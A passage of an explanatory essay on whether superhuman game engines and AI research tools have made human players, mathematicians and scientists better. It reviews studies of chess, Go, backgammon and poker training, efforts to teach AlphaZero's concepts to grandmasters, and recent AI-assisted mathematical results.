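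After the match, Shin said he had recovered by playing independently of AI. *I Played My Own Go Instead of Imitating AI* (Edaily, 2026) describes his two wins after the first defeat as a return to his own game. Shin also told Kim that AI was something to understand rather than imitate. It is unclear how independent his play was, because he relied mainly on a long standard sequence in the second game. He has also studied with engines since 2017, so his own style must by now owe something to them.

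The clearest gain players describe is faster study. An engine can immediately show where a game went wrong, which might once have taken a group of professionals an evening to work out. Shin now sees little point in reviewing games with colleagues to find mistakes. But reviews also let players exchange views. Strong players usually review a game together afterwards, which is why Beheim treats the network of matches as a communication network. If both players consult KataGo instead, each may get a better answer, but they will also tend to get the same one. This could be one way engines make players more alike, though nobody has measured it.

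Standard moves are also disappearing as techniques invented by AI replace them, according to a 2022 book by the professional Shibano that Beheim cites. Fans and players may have valued some of the old moves for their elegance or for the exciting games they led to. Engines are built only to win, so neither quality affects their recommendations.

Top players describe AI's effect on their motivation very differently. Lee retired partly because he could no longer become the best, while Shin told Kim that the match had felt like a wall at first but that preparing for it gave him confidence. According to Edaily, Shin now wants to try again on less favourable terms. Fan Hui, a European champion who lost to AlphaGo before Lee did, also seems to have benefited. According to Scientific American, his play improved after he faced the program. These are only a few exceptional players, and interviews with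 today's champions will tend to favour AI because the players it discouraged most may have left the game.

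## What have computers done for players of chess and other games?

Chess players had useful machines to practise against about forty years before Go players did. The first chess computer for the home went on sale in 1977 and played like an amateur at best. Programs that anyone could buy overtook the best humans between about 2002 and 2006, and stronger neural-network programs followed in the late 2010s. The clearest evidence that computers made chess players better comes from the early machines, which were far from superhuman. Elite players kept improving after programs overtook them, but slowly, and nobody has separated the effect of the programs from that of the internet.

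### Practice partners weaker than masters

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses the Cold War as a natural experiment to measure the effect of chess computers. Western Europeans could buy them from 1977, but Soviet players had practically none until 1989, because no Soviet factory made a competitive model and a Western embargo kept microchips out. The study covers over 500,000 games played between 1970 and 2000 by more than 20,000 tournament players from the two regions.

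Access to chess computers gave players a one-time gain of about 11 Elo points on average. Under the Elo formula, that raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The effect is small partly because it averages over everyone in the region, including players who never used a chess computer. If half of the players trained with one and the other half gained nothing, those who trained gained about 22 points on average.

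The timing suggests that computers were the cause. Ratings in the two regions moved together before 1977, diverged while only Western players had computers, and converged again after 1989. A lasting Western advantage, such as greater wealth, would not explain why the gap opened and then closed. But Soviet players also gained other things around 1989, including more freedom to play abroad, which may partly explain why they caught up.

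The evidence on move quality is weaker. Gaessler and Piezunka graded 21 million moves with Stockfish and measured each player's average loss in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). With access to computers, the loss fell by 0.36 centipawns, too little to distinguish from chance. In games with the white pieces it fell by 0.71, which was statistically significant. That fits how people used the early machines, since owners usually played White because a computer playing White always opened the same way. But the difference between the results for White and Black could still be chance.

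Only players weaker than the best computer on sale clearly benefited. As the machines improved, they became useful to stronger players, but for years they had little to offer a master, who could foresee their replies. They also offered no chess knowledge beyond a good teacher's. They took the place of a human partner by providing a competent opponent at any hour, which many players could not otherwise find. Players still had to work out every move themselves. The gain was smaller in countries with more chess events per player, and so presumably more human partners. Players with access to computers also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they could practise at home.

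Chess computers also seem to have slowed the widening of the skill gap between players. Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings grew by 7 points in Western Europe and by 15 in the Soviet Union. Lee Sedol believes that AI has widened the gap in Go. Both effects could be real, because a machine below master level can help only players weaker than itself, while a superhuman one can help everybody, including those who know best how to use it.

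Training against computers gave players less experience of punishing sudden human mistakes, because computers don't lose concentration. Gaessler and Piezunka looked at games between Western and Soviet players and counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was among the largest 10%. A blunder by the opponent raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access to computers, and by just under 30 for players with access.

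This drawback was smaller than the benefit. By the same estimates, access raised a player's chance of winning by 7.7 points when the opponent didn't blunder and by 4.9 points when he did. The explanation is also uncertain, since the researchers knew where players lived but not how they trained. Improved players might simply have depended less on blunders to win. Still, players can easily follow the two researchers' advice in INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* to combine computer training with practice against people.

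### Elite players and superhuman engines

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, used Stockfish to grade the moves of the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65 in each year from 1985 to 2021. They analysed 11.6 million decisions, including the opponents' moves. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level know by heart, and everything after move 60.

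These limits make the study a useful counterpart to the research on Go, where the measured gains were mostly in the opening. Any improvement that Bilalić and colleagues found must have come later in the game. Some of it could still come from memory, because top players often prepare well beyond move ten.

The top 20 improved gradually. Their accuracy, a score based on how much each move reduced the player's winning chances, was fairly flat until the mid-1990s, rose until the early 2010s and then levelled off. A statistical test found no sudden changes. Juniors improved abruptly around 1999 and more slowly afterwards. The over-65s seemed to improve from the mid-2010s, but that result is less reliable because few of them had played regularly in earlier years.

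The juniors' jump came before programs could beat the best humans. Juniors were about 200 Elo points weaker than the top players, so by the late 1990s they could already buy programs stronger than themselves. This matches what Gaessler and Piezunka found for ordinary tournament players a decade or two earlier. But home computers, large game databases and the internet all reached young players at about the same time. A teenager far from any chess centre could then study grandmasters' games and play strong opponents online, which might have helped her even without an engine.

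The top players' accuracy also rose with the strength of the best available engine, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that better engines caused the improvement, because any two things that grew over the period will be correlated, including accuracy and the number of internet connections. Also, if more people take up chess seriously, the 20 best of them will tend to be stronger even if nobody's training has changed. The study has no comparison group to separate these influences, and Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence for the first wave of engines largely circumstantial.

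Other research suggests that young players now learn differently. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) found that the age profile of chess performance had shifted towards younger ages from one generation to the next, possibly because of digital training. The record for the youngest grandmaster, the highest title in chess, fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002. It has fallen by only a few months since, although engines have become much stronger.

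Neural-network engines did not visibly improve play at the top. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in 2017, and players could use a similar free program from 2018. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his hero and said in 2019 that it had made him a very different player. He went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020. Yet his measured accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was below its 2012–2013 peak, although still among his best.

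One possible reason is that Carlsen's new style, in which he often gave up pieces for long-term pressure, led to harder positions. As in Go, players can improve without their accuracy scores rising if the positions they face get harder. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, the last two years of data, but this is also hard to interpret because the pandemic disrupted tournaments. *Cognitive Performance in the Home Office* (Künn, Seel and Zegners, 2020) found that players performed worse when tournaments moved online.

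The simplest explanation for the difference from Go is that chess players had less left to learn. When the first superhuman Go program became public in 2017, the tools available to Go professionals went almost at once from much weaker than the players to much stronger. Chess players had already spent more than ten years with engines that could beat any of them. A stronger engine corrected some of the earlier engines' advice, but most of it was already good.

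### More draws at the same ratings

Below the elite level, draws became more common in chess after 2020. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, analysed 3.9 million slow tournament games from 2015 to 2023. The share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to 28% afterwards, while ratings hardly changed. The share rose by about the same amount when the same two players met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing cannot explain the increase.

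Stronger chess players draw more often, so draw rates can reveal a shared improvement that Elo ratings don't show. Before the pandemic, 27% of games between players rated 1,700 ended in draws, compared with 40% between players rated 2,300. Draw rates can't be used this way in Go because its games almost never end in draws.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated which earlier rating would produce the results that players with a given rating R now get:

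f(R) = 560 + 0.792R.

A player rated 1,700 after the pandemic got results like those of a player rated 1,906 before it. For ratings of 2,000 and 2,300, the equivalents were 2,144 and 2,382. The researchers connect the change to Stockfish 12, released free in September 2020, the first version to evaluate positions with a neural network.

The results look like a real rise in playing strength, but Stockfish 12 probably doesn't explain much of it. Players rated 1,700 had long had free access to engines enormously stronger than they were, so a further improvement in the engine seems unlikely to have taught them 200 points' worth of chess. The pandemic is at least as plausible a cause. Tournaments largely stopped for 18 months, during which many people played online, and those who improved came back with their old ratings. Players may also have become more willing to settle for a draw. The data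 contain no moves and no record of who used an engine, so they aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Training with an engine today

Most players now use engines to review their games as well as to practise against. Riedl and Bogert (*Who Benefits from AI?*, 2024) studied this on Lichess, a free website where players can have Stockfish grade every move of a finished game and show better ones. They followed about 52,000 people through up to 50 games each against computer opponents.

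Players requested an analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses, although they could presumably learn more from losses. Those who reviewed more losses played better in later games, and those who reviewed more wins played slightly worse. But keen players both review more and improve more. To correct for this, Riedl and Bogert used differences in access to analysis that should have little to do with keenness, such as how many games other people had analysed that day. After this correction, reviewing games with the engine had no effect on later play.

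That correction is open to question because it also relied on whether a player had already discovered the feature, and keen players probably discover it sooner. The average player took 53 days to reach 50 games, which is a short time to improve at chess. We therefore can't conclude much from the result about masters who study for years, but it does suggest that having a superhuman engine one click away does not help casual players much. The computers of the 1980s were much weaker, but they made their owners think through a whole game.

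In the same study, stronger players gained more from each analysis than weaker ones, though this estimate does not account for motivation. Using the engine also seems to have made players more alike. The variety of openings fell after updates to the site's analysis feature but rose after unrelated updates.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on language models that play chess, calls engines "virtually indispensable" in professionals' training and preparation. Gaessler and Piezunka quote Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, on what today's players have that he lacked as a boy in Russia: practice opponents that never tire, encyclopaedic opening books, huge collections of games and perfect play in some endgames.

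A master preparing for a particular opponent might look through the opponent's recent games, choose an opening he handles badly and use an engine to find a sound move he is unlikely to expect. She may pass over the engine's first choice, because he has probably studied it too. She memorises the main variations, but she also has to understand why they work, because sooner or later he will play something she hasn't prepared. Ben-Moshe and Genesove note that players used to doubt engines' evaluations of slow, strategic positions. Since neural networks removed most of that doubt, players have spent less time questioning the evaluations and more time trying to understand them.

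Masters still do much of their training without an engine. Coaches commonly tell players to write down their own analysis of a game before checking it, and to solve difficult positions without moving the pieces, as they must in a tournament. There is little direct evidence of how much training without an engine helps masters, but in a training experiment that Glessmer (2026) describes, chess players who could ask for extra help whenever they liked improved much less than those who could not.

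Tournaments ban engines because a phone can now run a program that would easily beat the world champion. Without a ban, the result would depend mostly on the software. Organisers of major events keep phones out of the playing hall and often scan players for hidden devices. The ban also gives players a strong reason to maintain their unassisted skill, since a professional who has relied on an engine at home instead of thinking for herself will soon lose games and income.

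### What became of advanced chess

After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted advanced chess, in which each player could consult a computer during play. In 1998 he played a match of it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, which ended 3–3. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. Kasparov concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

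For some years, a person and an engine together were stronger than either alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were skilled at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. This was expertise in assisted play, and it did not make them grandmasters without computers.

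Then engines improved until people had almost nothing to add. Bilalić and colleagues put the gap between Stockfish and the best human at about 700 Elo points, which means Carlsen would need around 1,000 games to have a chance of winning one. A player who overrules such an engine will nearly always choose a worse move. Advanced chess survives mainly in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation allows engines. Most top-level correspondence games end in draws.

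### Backgammon and poker

Backgammon experts changed some of their opening moves because of a computer more than twenty years before Go professionals did. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their pieces around a board, and landing on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned mainly by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best humans.

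With certain opening rolls, such as a four and a one, most experts used to "slot", which meant leaving a lone piece on a valuable point near their home and hoping to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead separated the two pieces furthest from home, which risked less. Experts played out the positions many times, found that the program's move was better, and largely gave up slotting with those rolls.

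Later backgammon programs surpassed the best humans, and players now use them to grade recorded matches by the average size of the players' errors. Many players believe that the standard of play has risen greatly, and this grading can test that belief, at least for older matches that someone wrote down or filmed. But a higher standard would not by itself show that programs caused the improvement, because backgammon has no comparison group like the Korean Go players who lost access to engines during military service.

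In poker, the main surprise was the size of the bets. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the program Libratus defeated champions at two-player poker in 2017 with aggressive "overbets", bets larger than all the money already in the pot. Top players did not use overbets in this way at the time. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Pluribus also often opened the betting in a new round after calling an opponent's bet in the previous one, which players had mocked as a beginner's mistake.

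Professional poker players now study with solvers, programs that calculate a nearly unbeatable strategy for a given situation, and large bets have become a normal part of the game. Whether they play better without help is much harder to tell than in chess. Luck decides individual hands, players often don't reveal their cards, and winnings, like Elo ratings, depend on how good the opponents are.

Grading each decision against a solver would be an imperfect measure of a poker player's skill. A solver's strategy protects a player against any opponent, but it doesn't win as much as possible from a weak one. Against someone who folds too often, for example, the most profitable play is to bluff more than the solver recommends, and the grading would count this as an error. The evidence that poker professionals have improved is therefore mostly their own testimony and the visible change in how they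 bet.

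## Can the best humans be taught what a superhuman system knows?

Chess and Go players have mostly had to work out for themselves why a program's moves are good. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched inside AlphaZero for ideas that don't appear in human games. They used examples of those ideas to teach four of the world's best chess players. Afterwards, all four found more of AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen before. This is encouraging, but a study of four players and about a hundred test positions can't show how much the players learned or whether it lasted.

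Earlier researchers had mostly searched AlphaZero for ideas that people already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its neural network, although the program had been trained without human games. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in the network that people didn't already have.

### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide a search through possible lines of play. Each layer of the network turns the position into a list of numbers, called activations. The 19th layer, where the researchers did much of their work, produces 16,384 of them.

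Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps a player or program solve a task. They represent it as a direction in the space of activations, which is another list of numbers, v. To measure how strongly a position with activations z shows the concept, they multiply each number in v by the matching number in z and add the results, written v·z. This method assumes that the network stores concepts linearly, so it will miss any concepts the network stores differently.

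To find v, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it rated lower. If a single idea explains the preference, such as making the pieces more active, positions along the preferred line should show more of it at every step. The researchers therefore solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T.

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the lower-rated line, and T is the number of moves compared. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which leaves only the activations that matter for the comparison. In practice the inequality needs some margin, because v = 0 would otherwise satisfy it. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

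Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 after the preferred move and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 after the other. The smallest v that separates the two would use only the first activation. Many ideas would fit a single comparison, so Schut and colleagues add more lower-rated lines that branch off at later moves. They reverse the inequality when AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. If the search rated two lines about equally, they drop the pair because the choice may have been arbitrary.

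They also favoured advanced ideas by choosing positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

### Keeping only what is teachable and new

Most directions found this way don't help a chess player, because they describe a familiar idea or fit only one position. To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues first collected other positions in which the same v separated the preferred line from a lower-rated one. They call these positions prototypes. Their student was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

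The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. With the right prototypes, 50 rounds of training on a small set of positions brought the student to a level on that concept that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The filter for novelty compares AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and found that, in layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each v from the k most important directions in each set:

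novelty = error using the human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

"New" here means missing from a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Humans may still know a concept that is new in this sense, since a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely has a chance to appear in games. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage, but argue that using a familiar idea in an unfamiliar kind of position can still be new.

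### Four grandmasters and a pawn on h6

The four participants ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in four positions per concept. In the second, they studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's moves and calculations. In the third, they tried to solve four new positions per concept. The researchers assigned positions to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which positions shared a concept.

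| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last score may be a misprint, because the paper gives this player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16. If the score was 7, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 (46%).

On White's ninth move in one of the published positions, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5 instead, then retreated to e3 after Black attacked it by pushing a pawn to h6. This led to the grandmaster's position one move later, but with Black's pawn on h6 instead of h7.

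White's queen sacrifice works only because Black's pawn is on h6 rather than h7. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White gives up her queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count. But the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed, and White stands better. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

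Players have long known how to provoke a weakness with a bishop, and queen sacrifices are rare but famous. This concept was surprising because it combined the two for a slow positional advantage. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four positions before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. The published standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that average, is 0.12, which looks too small. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and results that varied so much across 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be statistically significant, but by a narrower margin than the published figures suggest. Nearly half of the gain came from one player, who had started at zero.

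A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the student network's training was compared with training on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned the general lesson that the natural move is probably wrong in these puzzles, rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely look for hidden ideas. They could have tested it without recruiting anyone else by including positions from the other grandmasters' concepts in each player's final test. Equal improvement on those positions would suggest that the players had learned the general lesson.

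The study also had no delayed test, so it measured performance shortly after practice rather than lasting learning. It didn't measure tournament results either. A player given a puzzle knows there is something to find, but in a tournament she has to notice the opportunity herself, among dozens of ordinary positions and with the clock running.

### When a machine's discovery survives among people

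If a few experts do learn something from a machine, it matters more if they can pass it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people recruited online and a simple game. Players made ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each link they crossed gained or cost them points. Taking the best immediate reward each time earned at most 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200. The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 at the start, which opened up links worth 400 each. It earned up to

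3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points.

A small neural network found this strategy after about five minutes of training. People almost never found it, because few will keep accepting losses without knowing what comes after them.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines, and everyone else was human. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one to learn from. She knew some players might be machines, but not which. She watched her chosen player solve four networks, copied each solution and then tried the same network alone. Afterwards she solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from her solutions.

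In the all-human populations, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to copy. The strategy survived through every later generation in 9 of these 15 populations and died out in the other six. People in the populations that began with machines outscored those in the all-human populations by an average of 405 points in the first generation of learners and 229 in the last. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of the people in the populations that began with machines could describe the strategy in writing, so they had learned the principle as well as the moves.

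Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, it must be easy enough to learn and pass on, and its advantage must be visible. In their computer simulation, introducing machines led to lasting gains when learners copied the best performer, but not when they copied someone at random.

The number of learners matters too. If each learner has a 70% chance of picking up a strategy, a chain with one person per generation will preserve it for four generations only 24% of the time. If eight people try to learn it from someone who knows it, the chance that all eight fail is about 1 in 15,000.

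New openings in Go meet all three conditions fairly well. Professionals had missed them for centuries, a corner sequence is short enough to memorise, and an engine shows its advantage as a percentage. AlphaZero's chess concepts may fail the second condition, since even the researchers struggled to describe them. In Brinkmann and colleagues' pilot experiments, people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of actions. But their final strategy, accepting early losses to reach the big rewards, fits in a sentence. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how simple but counterintuitive ideas spread than about whether grandmasters could teach each other what they learned from AlphaZero.

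### Telling a true explanation from a plausible one

Someone who learns by watching a program's games sees its moves but has to come up with the reasons herself. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, DeepMind's David Silver explains why AlphaGo's 37th move was so strange. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Players learn from a young age to use it only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth.

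A player watching might conclude that fifth-line shoulder hits are generally good, or that this one worked only because of the stones around it. Both explanations fit the game, so to choose between them she has to find other positions where they imply different moves and see what the program plays there. This takes many games, which may be one reason professionals improved so little from AlphaGo's match alone.

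An engine lets her run such tests herself. The explanation for AlphaZero's bishop move is that a pawn on h6 weakens Black's king enough to justify giving up the queen. She can put the pawn back on h7 and ask the engine to evaluate the sacrifice again. If White still stood better, the explanation would be wrong. But moving the pawn changes other things too, such as whether it guards g5, so the test can show that the pawn's position matters but not exactly why. Schut and colleagues suggest similarly letting future participants play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds.

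The machine provides examples of an extracted concept, but people have to put the concept into words, and those words may describe it poorly. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its strong play.

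Schut and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the grandmasters no verbal explanations. Anyone who names a concept can test the description by showing people only that description and asking them to pick out new positions that score highly on v. Even an accurate description might not explain the program's choices, since v could separate good lines from bad ones without causing the program's preference. To check this, researchers can change the activations along v and see whether the program chooses a different move.

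Explanations in ordinary language are the easiest to absorb and the hardest to check. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, built LoGos, a language model that discusses a Go position in words before it chooses a move. They trained it on more than 10 million positions with KataGo's analysis and on 100,000 written commentaries, and then rewarded it for good answers. When LoGos chose KataGo's favourite move, its reward was

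r = 1 − 0.1 × 10|ŵ − w| / (1 + 10|ŵ − w|),

where ŵ is its estimate of the winning chances and w is KataGo's. The reward therefore lay between 0.9 and 1, depending on how close the estimate was. Lower-ranked moves earned less.

The reward from this formula doesn't depend on whether the discussion is true, so a good move gets the same reward with a false explanation as with a correct one. Bad reasoning will often lead to bad moves, so training puts some indirect pressure on the explanations, but the model can still give a convincing explanation for a move it chose for other reasons. In one published example, LoGos's explanation for preferring a move is partly that White has already committed stones to the lower right corner, a reason a human teacher might also give. A player could test this reason by removing some of those stones and checking whether LoGos and KataGo still prefer the move.

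LoGos plays at about the level of a human professional, so it probably has little to teach the best players. Researchers are doing similar work in chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, which connects a chess network to a language model that explains its moves. The language model works from the chess network's own activations, so its explanations are more likely to reflect what the network computed, though this isn't guaranteed. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) is another attempt to put strategies into words.

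*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging a machine's explanation by whether it enables people to solve new problems that they could not solve before. The paper cites a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a program had learned. Grandmasters may need verbal explanations less, because they have spent their lives extracting ideas from positions, but a good description might have helped them too.

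An explanation can pass this test without being the machine's real reason. The remark about the lower right corner could help a player choose better moves in similar positions even if it had nothing to do with LoGos's choice. But then she couldn't rely on it to predict when LoGos will make a mistake.

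## Has AI made scientists and mathematicians better, or only their results?

AI has given mathematicians and scientists many new results, and experts have understood some of them within days. It is much less clear whether this has made anyone a better researcher. The evidence is mainly published papers and experts' own accounts, and neither shows what a researcher can do without the AI.

Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm that a theorem is true even when no mathematician has followed the argument. An expert who then works out why the theorem is true has gained understanding. If she goes on to prove, without AI, theorems she couldn't have proved before, her ability has improved too.

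### A pattern in knot theory

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), published in Nature, describes a project in which mathematicians still did most of the thinking. They studied knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Knot theorists describe knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same when you pull the loop around without cutting it. Some invariants come from the geometry of the space around the knot, such as its volume. Another, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. The mathematicians suspected an undiscovered link between the geometric and algebraic invariants.

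The team trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from a list of its geometric invariants. The network did far better than chance, so some link had to exist. The team then measured how strongly the prediction responded to a small change in each input, and three of the inputs stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is always close to twice the signature σ:

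|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where vol(K) is the volume for the knot K, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large collections of knots agreed with this, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke it. They brought in another of the geometric invariants, the injectivity radius inj(K), which is small where the space around the knot is pinched, and proved that

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

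for every hyperbolic knot, the type that has this kind of geometry.

The network could predict a signature, but it could not state or prove a conjecture. The mathematicians had to understand the pattern themselves to turn it into a theorem.

Dharna and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, in which a program proposed quantum-optics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Mario Krenn and his colleagues worked out the principle behind one of these designs and named it "entanglement by path identity". Physicists have since built other experiments on that principle. This case comes about as close as any of these older ones to showing that a machine's idea led people to do better work of their own.

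### Digesting a counterexample

By 2026, AI systems could find major results without this division of labour. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the answer.

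The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning that inputs close to each other always give different outputs. The conjecture held that such a map must then be reversible everywhere. Fable's map has three inputs and three outputs:

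F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from that output alone which input produced it.

Anyone who knows some algebra can check the counterexample in a few minutes and still have no idea why it works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains how unlikely it looks. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them have to be zero. The map's three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each.

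Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) could have come from L = t − 1, L = t − 2 or L = t − 3, so the product alone doesn't reveal the original pair. But if we know that the pair was close to L = t − 1 and Q = (t − 2)(t − 3), and the product has roots at 1.01, 1.99 and 3.02, then the root near 1 must belong to L. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample must be.

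The rest of the argument makes the pairs (L, Q) and their products both three-dimensional. L and Q have five coefficients in total, while the cubic has four. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale with a condition that also prevents L and Q from sharing a root. He then fixes one coefficient of the cubic. The products now fill an ordinary three-dimensional space, but the pairs form a curved three-dimensional space inside a five-dimensional one. Tao shows by calculation that polynomials in three free coordinates describe this curved space completely. In those coordinates, multiplying L by Q is Fable's map, apart from trivial changes of variable.

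There are essentially three ways to choose the slice of cubics, and only one makes the curved space so simple. Tao can verify this but still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, gives a more limited explanation of why the formula contains the terms it does. It leaves the coefficients as an open problem, while in Tao's account they follow from the construction.

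Tao's post is dated 21 July, only one day after the announcement, but he had help. Others had already explained the example geometrically, and he wrote his version as an exercise, using little algebraic geometry. He also says he discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and had it confirm several calculations.

Tao's post is good evidence of understanding, because it replaces most of the coincidences with reasons. It also gives other mathematicians something to vary, such as the degrees of the polynomials. It can't show that he or his readers have become better at finding counterexamples. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, and it would be stronger evidence if a person settled that case with the same idea.

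### Who wrote the simpler proofs?

A simpler proof is another sign of understanding, since its author has to know which parts of the original matter. Several simpler proofs appeared after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula made of three-part conditions, such as "a or b or not c". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero.

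OpenAI's algorithm beats this bound. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, the exponent in its running time grows like

n log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. It does so extremely slowly. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, the expression reaches half of n only when n is about 2²⁵⁶, far more variables than any computer could store. So the value of the result, at least for now, lies in what people can learn from it.

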